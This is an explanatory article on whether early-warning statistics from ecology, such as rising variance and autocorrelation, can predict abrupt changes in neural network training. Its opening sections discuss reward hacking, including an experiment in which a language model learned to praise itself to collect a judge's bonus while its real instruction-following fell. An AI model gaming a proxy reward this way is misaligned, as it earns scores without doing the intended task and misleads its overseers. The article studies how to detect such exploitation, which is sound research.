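# Early-Warning Signals for Tipping Points in Neural Network Training

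## Tipping points, training runs and proxy exploitation

An early-warning signal is a statistic computed from a system's recent behaviour to judge whether an abrupt change is near. Ecologists and climate scientists use such signals for lakes, forests and ocean currents. The two best known are rising variance, where a measured quantity swings more widely around its average, and rising autocorrelation, where each measurement resembles the one before it more closely. Neural networks also change abruptly during training. A network may fail at a task for thousands of steps and then master it within a few hundred, or a language model whose answers had been improving may start to collect its reward through a trick. Whether the same statistics can predict these changes depends on how the changes come about.

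### A lake that turns murky

Many shallow lakes start out with clear water and a dense bed of underwater plants. Farm runoff and wastewater add nutrients year after year, and for a long time the water hardly changes. Then the plants vanish and the lake turns murky. *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems* (Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues, 2001) treated this as one of the best-studied cases of a sudden shift between two stable states.

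A stable state is a condition to which a system returns after a small disturbance. Clear water is stable because the plants keep it clear: they hold down the sediment, take up nutrients and shelter the tiny animals that graze on algae. Murky water is stable too, as Scheffer (2001), in *Alternative Attractors of Shallow Lakes*, explains. Too little light reaches the bottom for plants to grow, waves and fish stir up the bare mud, and the fish eat the grazers. The nutrient supply is the slowly changing condition, slow compared with the time the lake needs to settle after a storm. A tipping point, or bifurcation in the language of mathematics, is a value of that condition at which the present stable state disappears or loses its stability. (Some writers use "tipping" more widely. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping points and cascading transitions*, also count jumps that chance disturbances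 or very fast changes in conditions bring about.)

Scheffer and colleagues give a minimal model of such a lake. Let $x$ stand for murkiness, or more exactly for the nutrients suspended in algae. Then

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = a - bx + r\,\frac{x^p}{x^p + h^p}$$

where $a$ is the inflow of nutrients, $b$ is the rate at which the lake loses them, and the last term is recycling inside the lake. Recycling stays close to zero until $x$ approaches the threshold $h$, and then it climbs steeply, more steeply for larger $p$.

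The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not describe a real lake. With $b$, $r$ and $h$ set to 1 and $p$ set to 8, the stable level of $x$ rises to 0.62 as the inflow $a$ rises from 0 to 0.60. The rise is almost proportional, so the level gives no warning of the coming jump. At $a = 0.66$ the clear state, by then at $x = 0.77$, disappears, and $x$ climbs to about 1.64. Cutting the inflow back to 0.65 lowers $x$ very little, because the murky state persists until $a$ drops below 0.39. Ecologists call this lag hysteresis.

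The return rate, the speed at which a small disturbance decays, falls well before the jump. It is 1 with no inflow, 0.72 at $a = 0.60$, 0.35 at $a = 0.65$, and zero at the tipping point. This gradual loss of recovery speed is called critical slowing down. It is the reason to expect variance and autocorrelation to rise before the jump, because the lake has not yet recovered from one disturbance when the next arrives.

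Evidence from real lakes is mixed. In *Resilience of Alternative Stable States during the Recovery of Shallow Lakes*, Ibelings, Portielje and colleagues report that Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands lost its plants in the late 1960s, when phosphorus was above 0.20 milligrams per litre, and that the plants returned only after it fell below 0.10. The model predicts such a gap, but they add that field data alone could not formally demonstrate cause and effect. In *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns*, Davidson, Sayer and colleagues (2023) simulated lakes with and without two alternative stable states, worked out which statistical patterns distinguish them, and looked for those patterns in chlorophyll, a measure of algae, from 902 shallow lakes in Denmark and the north-eastern United States. The real lakes matched the simulations without alternative states.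 With five-year averages, nutrients alone accounted for more than 80% of the variation in chlorophyll, although only 99 of the lakes had records long enough for that test.

The two findings may conflict less than they seem to. When managers cut the phosphorus flowing into Lake Veluwe in 1979, the algae declined promptly, but the water took longer to clear because wind and bottom-feeding fish kept stirring up the mud. A lake might therefore show hysteresis in its plants but very little in its chlorophyll. Still, if ecologists dispute whether their standard example has two stable states, a steep curve from a training run is poor evidence that a network had two stable states.

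### Training a network

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. The loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. In gradient descent, a program calculates which direction to move the weights in to reduce the loss fastest, moves them a small distance that way, and repeats. Using the whole dataset for each step would take too much computation, so each step uses a small random batch of examples. Because the batches differ, the weights follow a jittery path.

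This jitter constantly disturbs a network in small ways, roughly as weather disturbs a lake. The training log, which records the loss and other quantities at each step, is the time series. Engineers also save copies of the weights at intervals, called checkpoints, so they can examine the network as it was at an earlier step. The lake's nutrient supply is harder to match. Phosphorus comes from outside the lake and rises slowly regardless of the lake's state, but in many training runs no outside condition is slowly changing. The weights change, but they are the system itself. Anyone applying the lake mathematics to training therefore has to specify what the slowly changing condition is.

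Grokking is the best-known abrupt change in this kind of training. A network suddenly generalises to unseen examples long after it has memorised the training examples. For example, a small network learning modular addition (addition on a clock face) may soon get every training sum right while doing no better than chance on sums it was not trained on. Thousands of steps later, its accuracy on those other sums rises sharply.

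Reinforcement learning trains a policy, which is a rule for selecting an action in each situation. It uses a reward, which is a number that scores each action, instead of a list of correct answers. In a language model, the network is the policy, and it assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. The training program samples responses according to those probabilities, a scorer rates them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Training can therefore reinforce only responses that the policy produces. A response with a probability of one in a million will almost never appear in a batch, so even a large reward for it will almost never affect the weights.

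### Proxy exploitation and its onset

The reward is nearly always a stand-in for something harder to measure. Suppose a company wants code that sorts any list, and rewards a model whenever its program passes five tests. A program that recognises the five test lists and prints stored answers earns the full reward without sorting anything. This is proxy exploitation, which means earning the measured reward without doing what its designers wanted it to measure. Much of the literature calls it reward hacking.

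A fully documented case comes from Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. In their experiments, a second language model, called a "judge", grades each response against a written rubric. Such judges have biases that a policy can learn to exploit. In ordinary training, nobody can cleanly separate the effects of quality and bias on a high grade, so Wang and colleagues added a bias of their own. They raised the grade by 0.5 whenever a response contained a chosen feature, such as explicit self-praise, and recorded the grade with and without this bonus. They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on the grade that included the bonus.

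On a dataset of instruction-following tasks, the model learned to praise itself. Its score on a separate test of instruction following fell from 31.7 before training to 23.7 after it, whereas the same training without the bonus raised the score to 33.3. This fits Wang and colleagues' formal definition, under which exploitation is happening when the average contribution of bias to the reward is rising while the average true quality is flat or falling. They cannot observe true quality directly, so they use the judge's grade without the bonus instead, which includes any biases the judge already had.

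To judge whether a signal came early, one also needs to know the onset of exploitation, defined as the first training step at which it passes a stated threshold. Wang and colleagues track two curves: the average gap between the grades with and without the bonus, and the share of high-scoring responses that contain the rewarded feature. They smooth both and find the first step at which each is above its threshold. Because any single pair of thresholds would be arbitrary, they try twelve pairs, take the most common step as the onset, and report the earliest and latest steps as a range.

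For self-praise on the instruction-following tasks, the choice of threshold barely matters. The onset is step 478, and other thresholds place it no later than step 492. With a bonus for a particular output format, the onset is step 301, but other thresholds place it as late as step 443. An alarm at step 350 of that run would have a lead time (the number of steps between an alarm and the event it warns of) of 93 steps under the strictest threshold, but would be 49 steps late under the loosest. A claim of early warning therefore means little until someone has stated the threshold, preferably before looking at the alarm.

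### Two ways for exploitation to begin

Proxy exploitation might begin the way a lake reaches a tipping point. The policy would start in a stable state, earning its reward by doing the task, and the noise from random batches would disturb it without dislodging it. As training went on, some condition would gradually make that state less stable. The policy would then recover more slowly from each disturbance, and its fluctuations would grow larger and last longer. These changes might be visible in the training log before exploitation began.

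The policy might instead discover the exploit by chance. For hundreds of steps, it almost never praises itself. Then a few responses happen to do so and score well. The update makes self-praise more likely, so the next batch contains more of it. No stable state weakens beforehand, so the log may show no warning until the exploit is already spreading. In two of the eight combinations of dataset and bonus that Wang and colleagues tried, exploitation never appeared. They suspect that the rewarded features were so rare on those tasks that the model needed many more steps to find them, which would fit chance discovery rather than a tipping point.

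Discussions of the subject tend to run together three claims that need separate evidence:

- **The change is sudden.** This concerns the shape of a curve, and it can hold for one run and fail for its neighbour. In most of Wang and colleagues' runs with exploitation, the rewarded feature spread rapidly within 100 steps of onset. In the run with the format bonus, its share among high-scoring responses took about 140 steps to creep from 20% to 30%.
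- **Something measurable precedes it.** Any quantity will do. If self-praise climbs from 1% of responses to 5% before the onset threshold is crossed, a simple count gives a warning, and no stable state need have weakened.
- **Critical slowing down precedes it.** This says that the return rate falls towards zero beforehand. It is the claim that the mathematics of the lake supports, and only for changes that happen in the way the lake's does.

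None of these claims proves the others. A policy that finds a way to exploit the proxy by chance can change suddenly with no warning. Slowing down can also occur without a later jump. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) cites work showing that the usual signals can also precede smooth, non-catastrophic changes.

For an engineer who only wants to know when to pause a run, any measurable precursor would be enough. Critical slowing down is attractive because it would be a generic one. Counting self-praise works if somebody already suspects self-praise, whereas a falling return rate could, in principle, reveal an exploit that nobody had thought to look for.

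The phrase "phase transition", which has a strict meaning in physics, makes it easier to confuse these claims. At a first-order transition a property jumps, as the density of water does when it boils. At a second-order transition the property changes continuously, as when heated iron gradually loses its magnetism until none is left at a critical temperature. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes note that critical slowing down in its original sense belongs to second-order transitions, while the collapse of a lake looks more like a first-order one. Slowing down still appears in the lake because its old state stops being stable at the tipping point. A storm, however, can tip the lake before it reaches that point.

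Machine-learning researchers often use "phase transition" for almost any steep stretch of a training curve, including grokking, the appearance of a new ability and the onset of exploitation, without identifying a slowly changing condition or showing that two stable states existed. Below, "phase transition" means only a fast change in some measured quantity during training, while "bifurcation" keeps its strict meaning.

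## Critical slowing down and what it predicts for gradient descent

Near a tipping point like the lake's, most details of a system stop mattering. Many different models reduce to one short equation there, with a single changing quantity $x$, a slowly changing condition $m$ and a supply of random disturbances:

$$dx = (m - x^2)\,dt + s\,dW$$

Here $dx$ is the change in $x$ over a very short time $dt$, $dW$ is a random kick with an average of zero and a variance of $dt$, and $s$ sets the strength of the kicks. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2026) starts from the same equation, written with different symbols.

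Without the kicks, $x$ stops changing when $x^2$ equals $m$, at $\sqrt{m}$ and $-\sqrt{m}$. The state at $\sqrt{m}$ is stable because $x$ falls when it is slightly above $\sqrt{m}$ and rises when it is slightly below. The state at $-\sqrt{m}$ is unstable because small deviations from it grow. It is the lower limit of the safe range, since once $x$ drops below it, $x$ keeps falling. As $m$ decreases, the two states move together until they meet and disappear at the tipping point, $m = 0$.

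To find the return rate, write $x = \sqrt{m} + u$, where $u$ is a small deviation from the stable state. Then

$$\frac{du}{dt} = m - (\sqrt{m} + u)^2 = -2\sqrt{m}\,u - u^2$$

For small $u$ the last term is negligible, so the deviation shrinks at $k$ times its size, where $k = 2\sqrt{m}$ is the return rate. After a time $t$, a fraction $e^{-kt}$ of the deviation remains.

Now put the kicks back, so that $du = -ku\,dt + s\,dW$. In each short interval, recovery removes $2k \times \text{variance} \times dt$ from the variance of $u$, and the kicks add $s^2\,dt$. The variance settles where these two amounts are equal. The autocorrelation follows from the decay: if $\Delta t$ is the time between measurements, a fraction $e^{-k\Delta t}$ of a deviation survives to the next measurement, and the kicks that arrive in between have nothing to do with it. So

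$$\text{variance} = \frac{s^2}{2k}, \qquad \text{lag-1 autocorrelation} = e^{-k\,\Delta t}$$

The variance and autocorrelation both rise as $k$ falls. With $s = 0.1$ and a measurement every 0.5 time units, the return rate at $m = 1$ is 2, the variance is 0.0025 and the autocorrelation is 0.37. The variance and autocorrelation rise to 0.005 and 0.61 at $m = 0.25$, and to 0.0125 and 0.82 at $m = 0.04$.

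The signals come late because the return rate depends on the square root of $m$, so the condition has to cover three quarters of the distance to the tipping point before the variance doubles. The lake's return rate also fell mostly near the end. *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* (Masuda, 2026) lists several other kinds of bifurcation at which the variance grows in inverse proportion to the distance itself, so the same rise in variance can mean different distances in different systems.

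### Getting the signals out of a record

An observer has only one record, in which $m$ was changing throughout, and so has to estimate the variance at a given $m$ from a short stretch of that record. The usual method is to compute the variance and autocorrelation over a rolling window, for example over measurements 1 to 100, then 2 to 101, and so on.

The average also moves, since the stable state slides from 1 to 0.2 in the example above. If it slides by 0.2 within one window, the slide alone adds about 0.0033 to the variance, which is more than the true variance of 0.0025 at the start. The slide also makes neighbouring measurements look alike. Analysts therefore detrend the record first by subtracting a fitted line or a smoothed curve. A curve that is too stiff leaves some of the trend behind, while one that is too flexible also removes the slow fluctuations around the average, which are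 the signal.

Choosing the window length involves a similar compromise, because a long window mixes early and late conditions while a short one gives noisy estimates. With 100 measurements, the standard error of the estimated variance is about 16% at $m = 1$ and about 32% at $m = 0.04$. The error grows near the tipping point because successive measurements are more alike, so each adds less information.

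To summarise the trend, analysts often use Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs of windows in which the later value is higher, minus the number in which it is lower, divided by the total number of pairs. A steady rise gives 1, a steady fall gives −1, and the series 1, 3, 2, 4 gives 0.67. Masuda points out that nobody knows what value is high enough to indicate a bifurcation, and that tau contains no information about how far away the bifurcation is. Tau can also be close to 1 when no bifurcation is coming, for example when random noise gradually gets stronger.

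Masuda's method replaces tau with a comparison of two fits. It raises an alarm when a curve that rises steeply towards a critical value fits the variances much better than a straight line does, three times in a row. In 100 simulated runs of a system with two stable states, it always raised an alarm before the tipping point. In one run, it raised the alarm when the condition was at 2.70 and forecast a tipping point at 3.19, while the true value was 3.08. The forecasts made at the earliest alarms, however, were far too low. Each run supplied up to 50 values of the condition with 100 measurements at each, which is roughly how much data the method takes to work in a clean simulation.

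### What the derivation assumes

The formulas treat $m$ as constant while the variance settles. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen express this assumption as two requirements: the disturbances must change much faster than the system recovers, and the system must recover much faster than the condition changes. The second requirement always fails eventually, because recovery takes longer and longer as the tipping point approaches.

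Pavithran and Sujith (2021), in *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals*, heated a wire mesh inside a metre-long air duct, which starts to roar when the heating power passes about 600 watts. When they raised the voltage steadily, the roar started late. In the fastest ramp they plot, it began about 470 watts above that threshold. Faster ramps also gave less warning. Autocorrelation rose well before the roar, but variance rose only at about the time the roar began.

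In *Critical Slowing Down in a Real Physical System*, Marconi, Alfaro-Bittner and colleagues (2024) measured recovery directly by briefly disturbing a laser and timing how long its light took to die away. At constant pump power (the power that drives the laser), recovery was slowest at the threshold where the laser switches on. When the pump power rose during the experiment, recovery was slowest after the power had passed that threshold, so the slowest point came too late to serve as a warning.

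A second assumption is that the noise is small and steady. At $m = 1$, the gap between the stable and unstable states is 40 times the standard deviation of $x$. At $m = 0.04$ it is less than four times, so a series of random kicks may push $x$ past the unstable state before $m$ reaches zero. Steadiness matters because the variance depends on $s^2$ as well as on $k$. If $s$ grows from 0.1 to 0.22, the variance rises about fivefold with no loss of stability. The autocorrelation does not change in that case, so it is useful to check both variance and autocorrelation.

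Third, the system must be resting near a stable state, and that state must lose stability smoothly. Many collapses do not meet this condition. Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013), in *Early warning signals*, describe a model of prey under predation in which the population fluctuates chaotically and then dies out at a critical level of predation. As predation approaches that level, the population's variance falls while its autocorrelation rises.

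Variance and autocorrelation can also both fall while the risk of a transition rises. Titus, Gelbaum and Watson (2019), in *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching*, consider a system whose safe region gets narrower without getting shallower. If the width halves, the return rate quadruples and the variance drops to a quarter, but chance escapes happen four times as often. In their simulation of a population losing territory, variance and autocorrelation both fell by more than half, which an analyst looking for slowing down would have taken as a sign that the population was getting safer. All 5,000 simulated populations were extinct by time 871.

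The fourth assumption is that someone is measuring the right quantity. Suppose a sensor measures $x$ plus an unrelated stable fluctuation of variance 0.05. As $m$ falls from 1 to 0.04, the variance of $x$ rises fivefold, but the measured variance rises only 19%, from 0.0525 to 0.0625. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen show that the variance of $x$ always dominates eventually, but perhaps only when the tipping point is very close. The choice of disturbance also matters. Marconi and colleagues explain that earlier attempts to measure slowing in a laser failed because the experimenters disturbed the pump, which has no effect on the light below the threshold.

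### Noisy gradient descent in a bowl

Near a minimum, the loss of a network with a single weight $w$ looks like a bowl, $\tfrac{1}{2}hw^2$. The curvature $h$ measures how steep the sides are. Gradient descent multiplies the slope $hw$ by the learning rate $\eta$ and subtracts the result from the weight. Random batches add an error $\varepsilon$ with variance $v$ to each slope, so

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,(h w_t + \varepsilon_t) = (1 - \eta h)\,w_t - \eta\,\varepsilon_t$$

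Each step keeps a fraction $1 - \eta h$ of the deviation and adds fresh noise, which makes $1 - \eta h$ the lag-1 autocorrelation. Once the variance has settled, one more step leaves it unchanged, so it equals $(1-\eta h)^2$ times itself plus $\eta^2 v$. Solving for it gives

$$\text{variance} = \frac{\eta v}{h\,(2 - \eta h)}$$

*Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Liu, Ziyin and Ueda, 2020) derives the same result for any number of weights.

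This is the same mathematics as for the lake, but in discrete steps and with $\eta h$ as the return rate. If the bowl flattens and $h$ falls towards zero, autocorrelation and variance both rise, as expected near a tipping point. But the formulas also contain $\eta$ and $v$, which engineers change on purpose. With $h = 1$, halving the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the autocorrelation from 0.90 to 0.95 and roughly halves the variance, even though no tipping point is approaching. Many training runs gradually lower the learning rate from an early peak to almost zero. In this model, that schedule alone produces a steady rise in autocorrelation and a Kendall's tau close to 1.

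Batch size works through $v$. Doubling the batch halves the noise variance, so the variance of the weight halves and its autocorrelation stays put.

Momentum is the most misleading setting. With momentum, each step also repeats a fraction $\beta$ of the previous step. Lee, Zummo and Wu (2026), in *A Nonlinear Time-Series Theory for Constant-step SGD with Momentum*, rewrite this as a rule in which each weight depends on its previous two values. This rule implies that the lag-1 autocorrelation is $1 - \eta h/(1+\beta)$, and the paper also gives the variance. At a learning rate of 0.1, raising $\beta$ from 0 to 0.9 increases the autocorrelation from 0.90 to 0.95 and the variance almost tenfold. An engineer who increases momentum during a run would therefore see both classic signals rise.

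The table lists these cases. The first row uses a learning rate of 0.1, a curvature of 1, a noise variance of 1 and no momentum. Each later row changes only the settings listed in that row.

| Change | Autocorrelation | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.053 |
| Learning rate halved | 0.95 | 0.026 |
| Batch size doubled | 0.90 | 0.026 |
| Momentum raised to 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Curvature falls to 0.1, noise constant | 0.99 | 0.50 |
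| Curvature falls to 0.1, noise falls with it | 0.99 | 0.050 |

Only the last two rows involve any loss of stability, and the difference between them matters because batch noise is not a fixed external disturbance. Liu and colleagues use the common approximation, which they call somewhat crude, that noise variance near a minimum is proportional to the curvature. If so, the noise weakens as the minimum flattens, which offsets the rise in variance that flattening would otherwise cause. The variance signal would then hardly change while the return rate fell by nine tenths, leaving autocorrelation as the only usable signal of the two.

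Momentum can also hide the slowing. With $\beta = 0.9$ and a learning rate of 0.1, the weight swings around the minimum as it settles, and the swings shrink by about 5% a step whether the curvature is 1 or 0.03. Lower curvature slows the return only when the curvature is below about 0.026. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen find the same pattern in physical systems with inertia, which swing around their stable state until they are fairly close to tipping. In their model, the velocity shows no slowing. By analogy, a loss of stability could be visible in a log of the weights but not in a log of how far they move at each step.

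### Choosing what to record

Training loss, the obvious quantity to record, is a poor choice in this model because its average barely changes as the curvature falls. *Exact information accounting for SGD methods* (2026) gives the average loss above the minimum for general noise, and for batch noise it is $\eta v / (2(2 - \eta h))$. When the curvature falls from 1 to 0.1, this quantity goes from 0.026 to 0.025. The weight moves about three times as far from the minimum, but the bowl is so much flatter that the average loss is no higher. The size of the loss fluctuations follows the average, so it does not grow either. The autocorrelation of the loss does rise, from 0.81 to 0.98, but a real log also includes the sampling error of each batch, which dilutes the rise.

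A network has millions of weights, and a tipping point may make its state less stable along only one combination of them. Most single weights would then show little sign of the change, like the badly placed sensor above. Recording more quantities increases the number of false alarms. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, applied to 1,000 quantities, should give about 50.

The interval between measurements also affects how easy it is to detect the rise in autocorrelation. If an engineer measures every step, a fall in curvature from 1 to 0.1 raises the autocorrelation from 0.90 to 0.99, which is hard to see. With a checkpoint every 100 steps, the same fall raises it from almost zero to 0.37.

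Training is much easier to experiment on than a lake, because an engineer can copy a checkpoint, nudge the weights of the copy, and continue both runs on the same batches. In the simple bowl, the noise cancels out of the difference between the two runs, which shrinks by the factor $1 - \eta h$ at every step. Lee and colleagues use such paired runs in their proofs to define how fast the influence of the starting point fades. The same comparison would measure the return rate directly, without windows, detrending or any assumption about the noise. It takes extra computation, and the nudge must have some component along the weakening direction. Engineers can also restart one checkpoint many times with different batches and measure the variance across the copies. Having enough data is probably the easiest of the assumptions to meet in training.

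### Flat directions, saddles and plateaus

It is harder to say whether a network in training is near a stable state at all. Large networks have many more weights than they need, so some combinations of weights can usually change without changing the loss. Gan (2026) notes in *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* that the minima then form a continuous surface instead of a single point. The curvature along that surface is zero, so a deviation along it never decays. In terms of the lake example, the return rate along the surface is zero from the start and stays there.

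Noise makes the weights drift along these nearly flat directions. *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026) finds that the variance in them grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, without levelling off in the period it covers. An analyst who pooled all the weights would see an autocorrelation close to 1 and a growing variance, even if the network were only drifting along the bottom of a loss valley.

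A plateau in the loss curve is often a saddle, a point where the loss curves upwards in some directions and downwards in at least one, although it can look like a stable state. Suppose the downward curvature is 0.001 and the learning rate is 0.1. The deviation from the saddle in that direction then grows by a factor of 1.0001 each step. If it starts at 0.01, it takes about 46,000 steps to reach 1. The fall in the loss depends on the square of the deviation, so only 1% of the fall has happened after half of those steps, and half of it happens in the last 3,500. On a plot, the loss seems to stay flat for a long time and then drop.

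The network leaves slowly and the drop is abrupt, but no stable state is about to vanish. The network's deviation grows at the same relative rate from the first step to the last, while the autocorrelation stays close to 1 and does not rise enough to be useful. Somebody who knew which direction to watch could measure this growth and have thousands of steps of warning, without relying on a falling return rate.

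The phrase "critical slowing down" adds to the confusion because physicists also use it for computations that take longer as a system gets larger. *The critical slowing down in training diffusion models* (2026) uses it this way. It shows that adding a layer makes training time grow with the logarithm of the system's size instead of its square, a result that doesn't involve a tipping point.

### The edge of stability

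Networks demonstrably approach one bifurcation during ordinary training. The factor $1 - \eta h$ passes zero when $\eta h = 1$ and reaches −1 at the bifurcation, when $\eta h = 2$. Above 2, the curvature $h$ is too large for the learning rate $\eta$. Each step overshoots the minimum by more than the previous deviation, so the weight oscillates around the minimum with growing amplitude.

In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) trained networks on the full dataset at every step, which removes the batch noise, and tracked the sharpness, meaning the curvature in the steepest direction. The sharpness kept rising until it reached $2/\eta$ and then stayed at or just above that value, a regime they call the edge of stability. In one image classifier trained with extremely small steps, it rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,228.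 They do not know why the sharpness rises.

Adding noise to the bowl model shows how the two signals would behave on the way. With a learning rate of 0.01, the threshold is a curvature of 200. For a noise variance of 1:

| Curvature | Autocorrelation | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.00053 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.00010 |
| 190 | −0.90 | 0.00053 |
| 199 | −0.99 | 0.0050 |

For the first half of the approach, the variance and the lag-1 autocorrelation both fall, as in critical speeding up. Then the variance climbs steeply while the autocorrelation keeps falling towards −1. Recovery does slow near the end, since each deviation is almost as large as the last, but the deviations alternate in sign, so a standard alarm for rising lag-1 autocorrelation would miss this. The correlation between measurements two steps apart would catch the slowdown, because it rises from 0 at a curvature of 100 to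 0.98 at 199.

Cohen and colleagues examined the crossing step by step in one of their runs. After the sharpness passed 200, the weights began to oscillate along the steepest direction. The oscillation was at first too small to affect the loss, which kept falling smoothly until it spiked about 215 steps after the crossing. Projecting the weights onto that direction therefore gave a warning of the spike that was not visible in the loss, but only after training had become unstable.

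After the spike, the loss resumes its fall, unevenly, and training succeeds. This outcome is unlike that of a lake that turns murky. Gan classifies the event as a flip bifurcation, in which a steady state gives way to an oscillation that repeats every two steps. Under certain conditions on the shape of the loss, the oscillation stays small and the weights drift towards less steep regions. *Stochastic learning flow* (2026) equates the variance in this setting with the squared size of the oscillation.

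The edge of stability mostly hinders attempts to predict new abilities or exploits. Cohen and colleagues found that full-batch training on a standard image dataset reached it at every reasonable learning rate and then stayed there. High variance along the steepest direction is therefore normal in such a run and is no reason to expect the network's behavior to change.

The threshold also depends on the training method. Momentum moves it to $(2 + 2\beta)/\eta$, or $3.8/\eta$ for $\beta = 0.9$. For Adam, which rescales the step for each weight, *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) puts it near $38/\eta$ after accounting for the rescaling. With small batches, the full-dataset sharpness no longer settles at a fixed value because each batch has its own loss surface. Researchers instead use batch sharpness, which *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026)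 computes by measuring each batch's curvature along that batch's own gradient and averaging the results.

Differences between batches can also make the variance diverge while the autocorrelation stays unremarkable. Lee and colleagues give a variance formula that allows the curvature to vary. If the curvature averages 1 and has a variance of 9 between batches, then without momentum the variance of the weight becomes infinite at a learning rate of 0.2, a tenth of the usual limit. The autocorrelation at that point is 0.80.

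### Which training transitions could qualify

The lake's mathematics applies only if something changes slowly while the rest of the network keeps up with it. Engineers can create this condition, for example by gradually changing the mixture of training data, the strength of weight decay (a penalty on large weights), or the penalty that keeps a reinforcement-learning policy close to the model it started from. If every setting stays fixed, the slow change has to come from the network itself, for example from the overall size of the weights, and the other weights have to settle quickly around it. The steady rise in sharpness shows that such slow internal drift can occur.

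A toy network shows that a real tipping point with real slowing is possible. Let it multiply an input by two weights, $a$ and $b$, so that the product $ab$ determines how much it uses some feature of the data. Let $c$ be the amount of use that fits the data best, and let $\lambda$ be the strength of weight decay. The loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(ab - c)^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}(a^2 + b^2)$$

When both weights are zero, the network does not use the feature. The curvature there, in the direction where $a$ and $b$ grow together, is $\lambda - c$, so weight decay keeps the feature switched off as long as $c$ is smaller than $\lambda$. Suppose that $\lambda = 0.5$ and that slow changes in the training data raise $c$ from 0 to 0.45. The curvature drops from 0.5 to 0.05. At a learning rate of 0.1, the autocorrelation rises from 0.95 to 0.995, and with constant noise the variance rises almost tenfold. The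 network starts to use the feature when $c$ passes 0.5. Every assumption holds in this example, and critical slowing down occurs before the new behaviour appears.

Adding one more layer removes the warning. With three weights and a product $abd$, the curvature at zero is $\lambda$ in every direction, whatever the value of $c$. The state that ignores the feature therefore stays just as stable as the data make the feature more valuable, even if a much better solution exists elsewhere. Neither signal changes unless the noise does. The network will move to the better solution only if random noise or some other disturbance pushes it there.

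The same three-layer network gives plenty of warning before it forgets the feature, even though it gives none before learning it. Suppose $c = 1$ and the network starts at the solution that uses the feature, while the weight decay slowly increases. The curvature in the direction where all three weights shrink equally falls from 3 with no decay to 0.77 at $\lambda = 0.40$ and 0.10 at $\lambda = 0.47$. Just beyond that, the solution disappears, as the lake's clear state did.

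## Transitions that give no such warning

The three-layer network described above can learn its feature only if noise pushes it there, and that jump does not require a loss of stability. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2018) divides abrupt transitions into three kinds by cause. In bifurcation-induced tipping, a changing condition removes or destabilises the system's current state, as happens in the lake. In noise-induced tipping, random disturbances push the system out of a state that is still stable. In rate-induced tipping, the stable state survives but moves too fast for the system to follow.

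They produce all three in one small climate model, which gives a mostly ocean-covered planet a single temperature and makes it reflect more sunlight as it cools. In one run, sunlight fades slowly until the warm state disappears. In another, sunlight stays constant and noise alone ends the warm period. For the rate-induced case, they shift the planet's reflectivity while a stable warm state exists throughout. The temperature lags behind but eventually catches up when the rate of the shift is 0.18 per year, and it never catches up when the rate is 0.19.

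Noise and speed can each cause a transition without weakening the stable state, so Ashwin and colleagues see no reason to expect variance and autocorrelation to rise beforehand. Their argument is strong for noise, but speed has turned out to be more complicated.

### Chance escapes from a stable state

Consider again the model $dx = (m - x^2)\,dt + s\,dW$, now with $m$ fixed at 0.25 and $s$ at 0.3. The stable state stays at 0.5 and the unstable one at −0.5. The return rate stays at 1, so the variance stays near 0.045, and with a measurement every 0.5 time units the autocorrelation stays near 0.61. The system is not approaching a tipping point, but a run of negative noise will eventually push $x$ below −0.5, and it will keep falling.

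To work out how long this takes, picture $x$ as a ball in a landscape of height $V(x) = x^3/3 - mx$, which has a valley at the stable state and a hilltop at the unstable one. Berglund (2011), in *Kramers' law*, reviews the standard formula for the mean waiting time $T$:

$$T \approx \frac{2\pi}{\sqrt{V''_{\text{valley}}\;|V''_{\text{top}}|}}\; e^{\Delta V/\varepsilon}, \qquad \varepsilon = \frac{s^2}{2}$$

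Here $\Delta V$ is the climb from the valley to the hilltop, and the two $V''$ terms are the curvatures at those two points. In this example both curvatures have size 1, the climb is 0.167 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.045, so the mean wait is about $6.28 \times 40.6$, or 255 time units. The formula is an approximation for weak noise, and integrating the exact expression numerically gives about 285.

The wait depends far more on the noise than on the return rate. Reducing $s$ from 0.3 to 0.2 raises the formula's estimate to about 26,000 time units, while the return rate stays at 1.

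The waiting time is also memoryless. Berglund explains why by dividing the record into blocks long enough that what happens in one doesn't affect the next. Each block is then a new attempt to escape, with the same small chance of success. *Chaotic Kramers' Law* (2025) uses the same argument in a study of the Atlantic Ocean's circulation. *Exit event from a metastable state and Eyring-Kramers law for the overdamped* (2018) shows that once a system has settled into its valley, the exit time follows an exponential distribution, the continuous version of counting die rolls until a six.

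When the mean escape time is 285 units, half of all runs escape within about 200 units, and one in twenty is still in place after 850. A run that has lasted 1,000 units has the same 3.4% chance of escaping in the next ten as a run that has lasted 100. Elapsed time therefore doesn't help predict when the jump will come. Past variance doesn't help either, because the variance isn't changing and a longer record only improves the estimate of it. Knowing the height of the barrier and the strength of the noise is enough to calculate the risk of escape accurately, but not to predict when a given run will escape.

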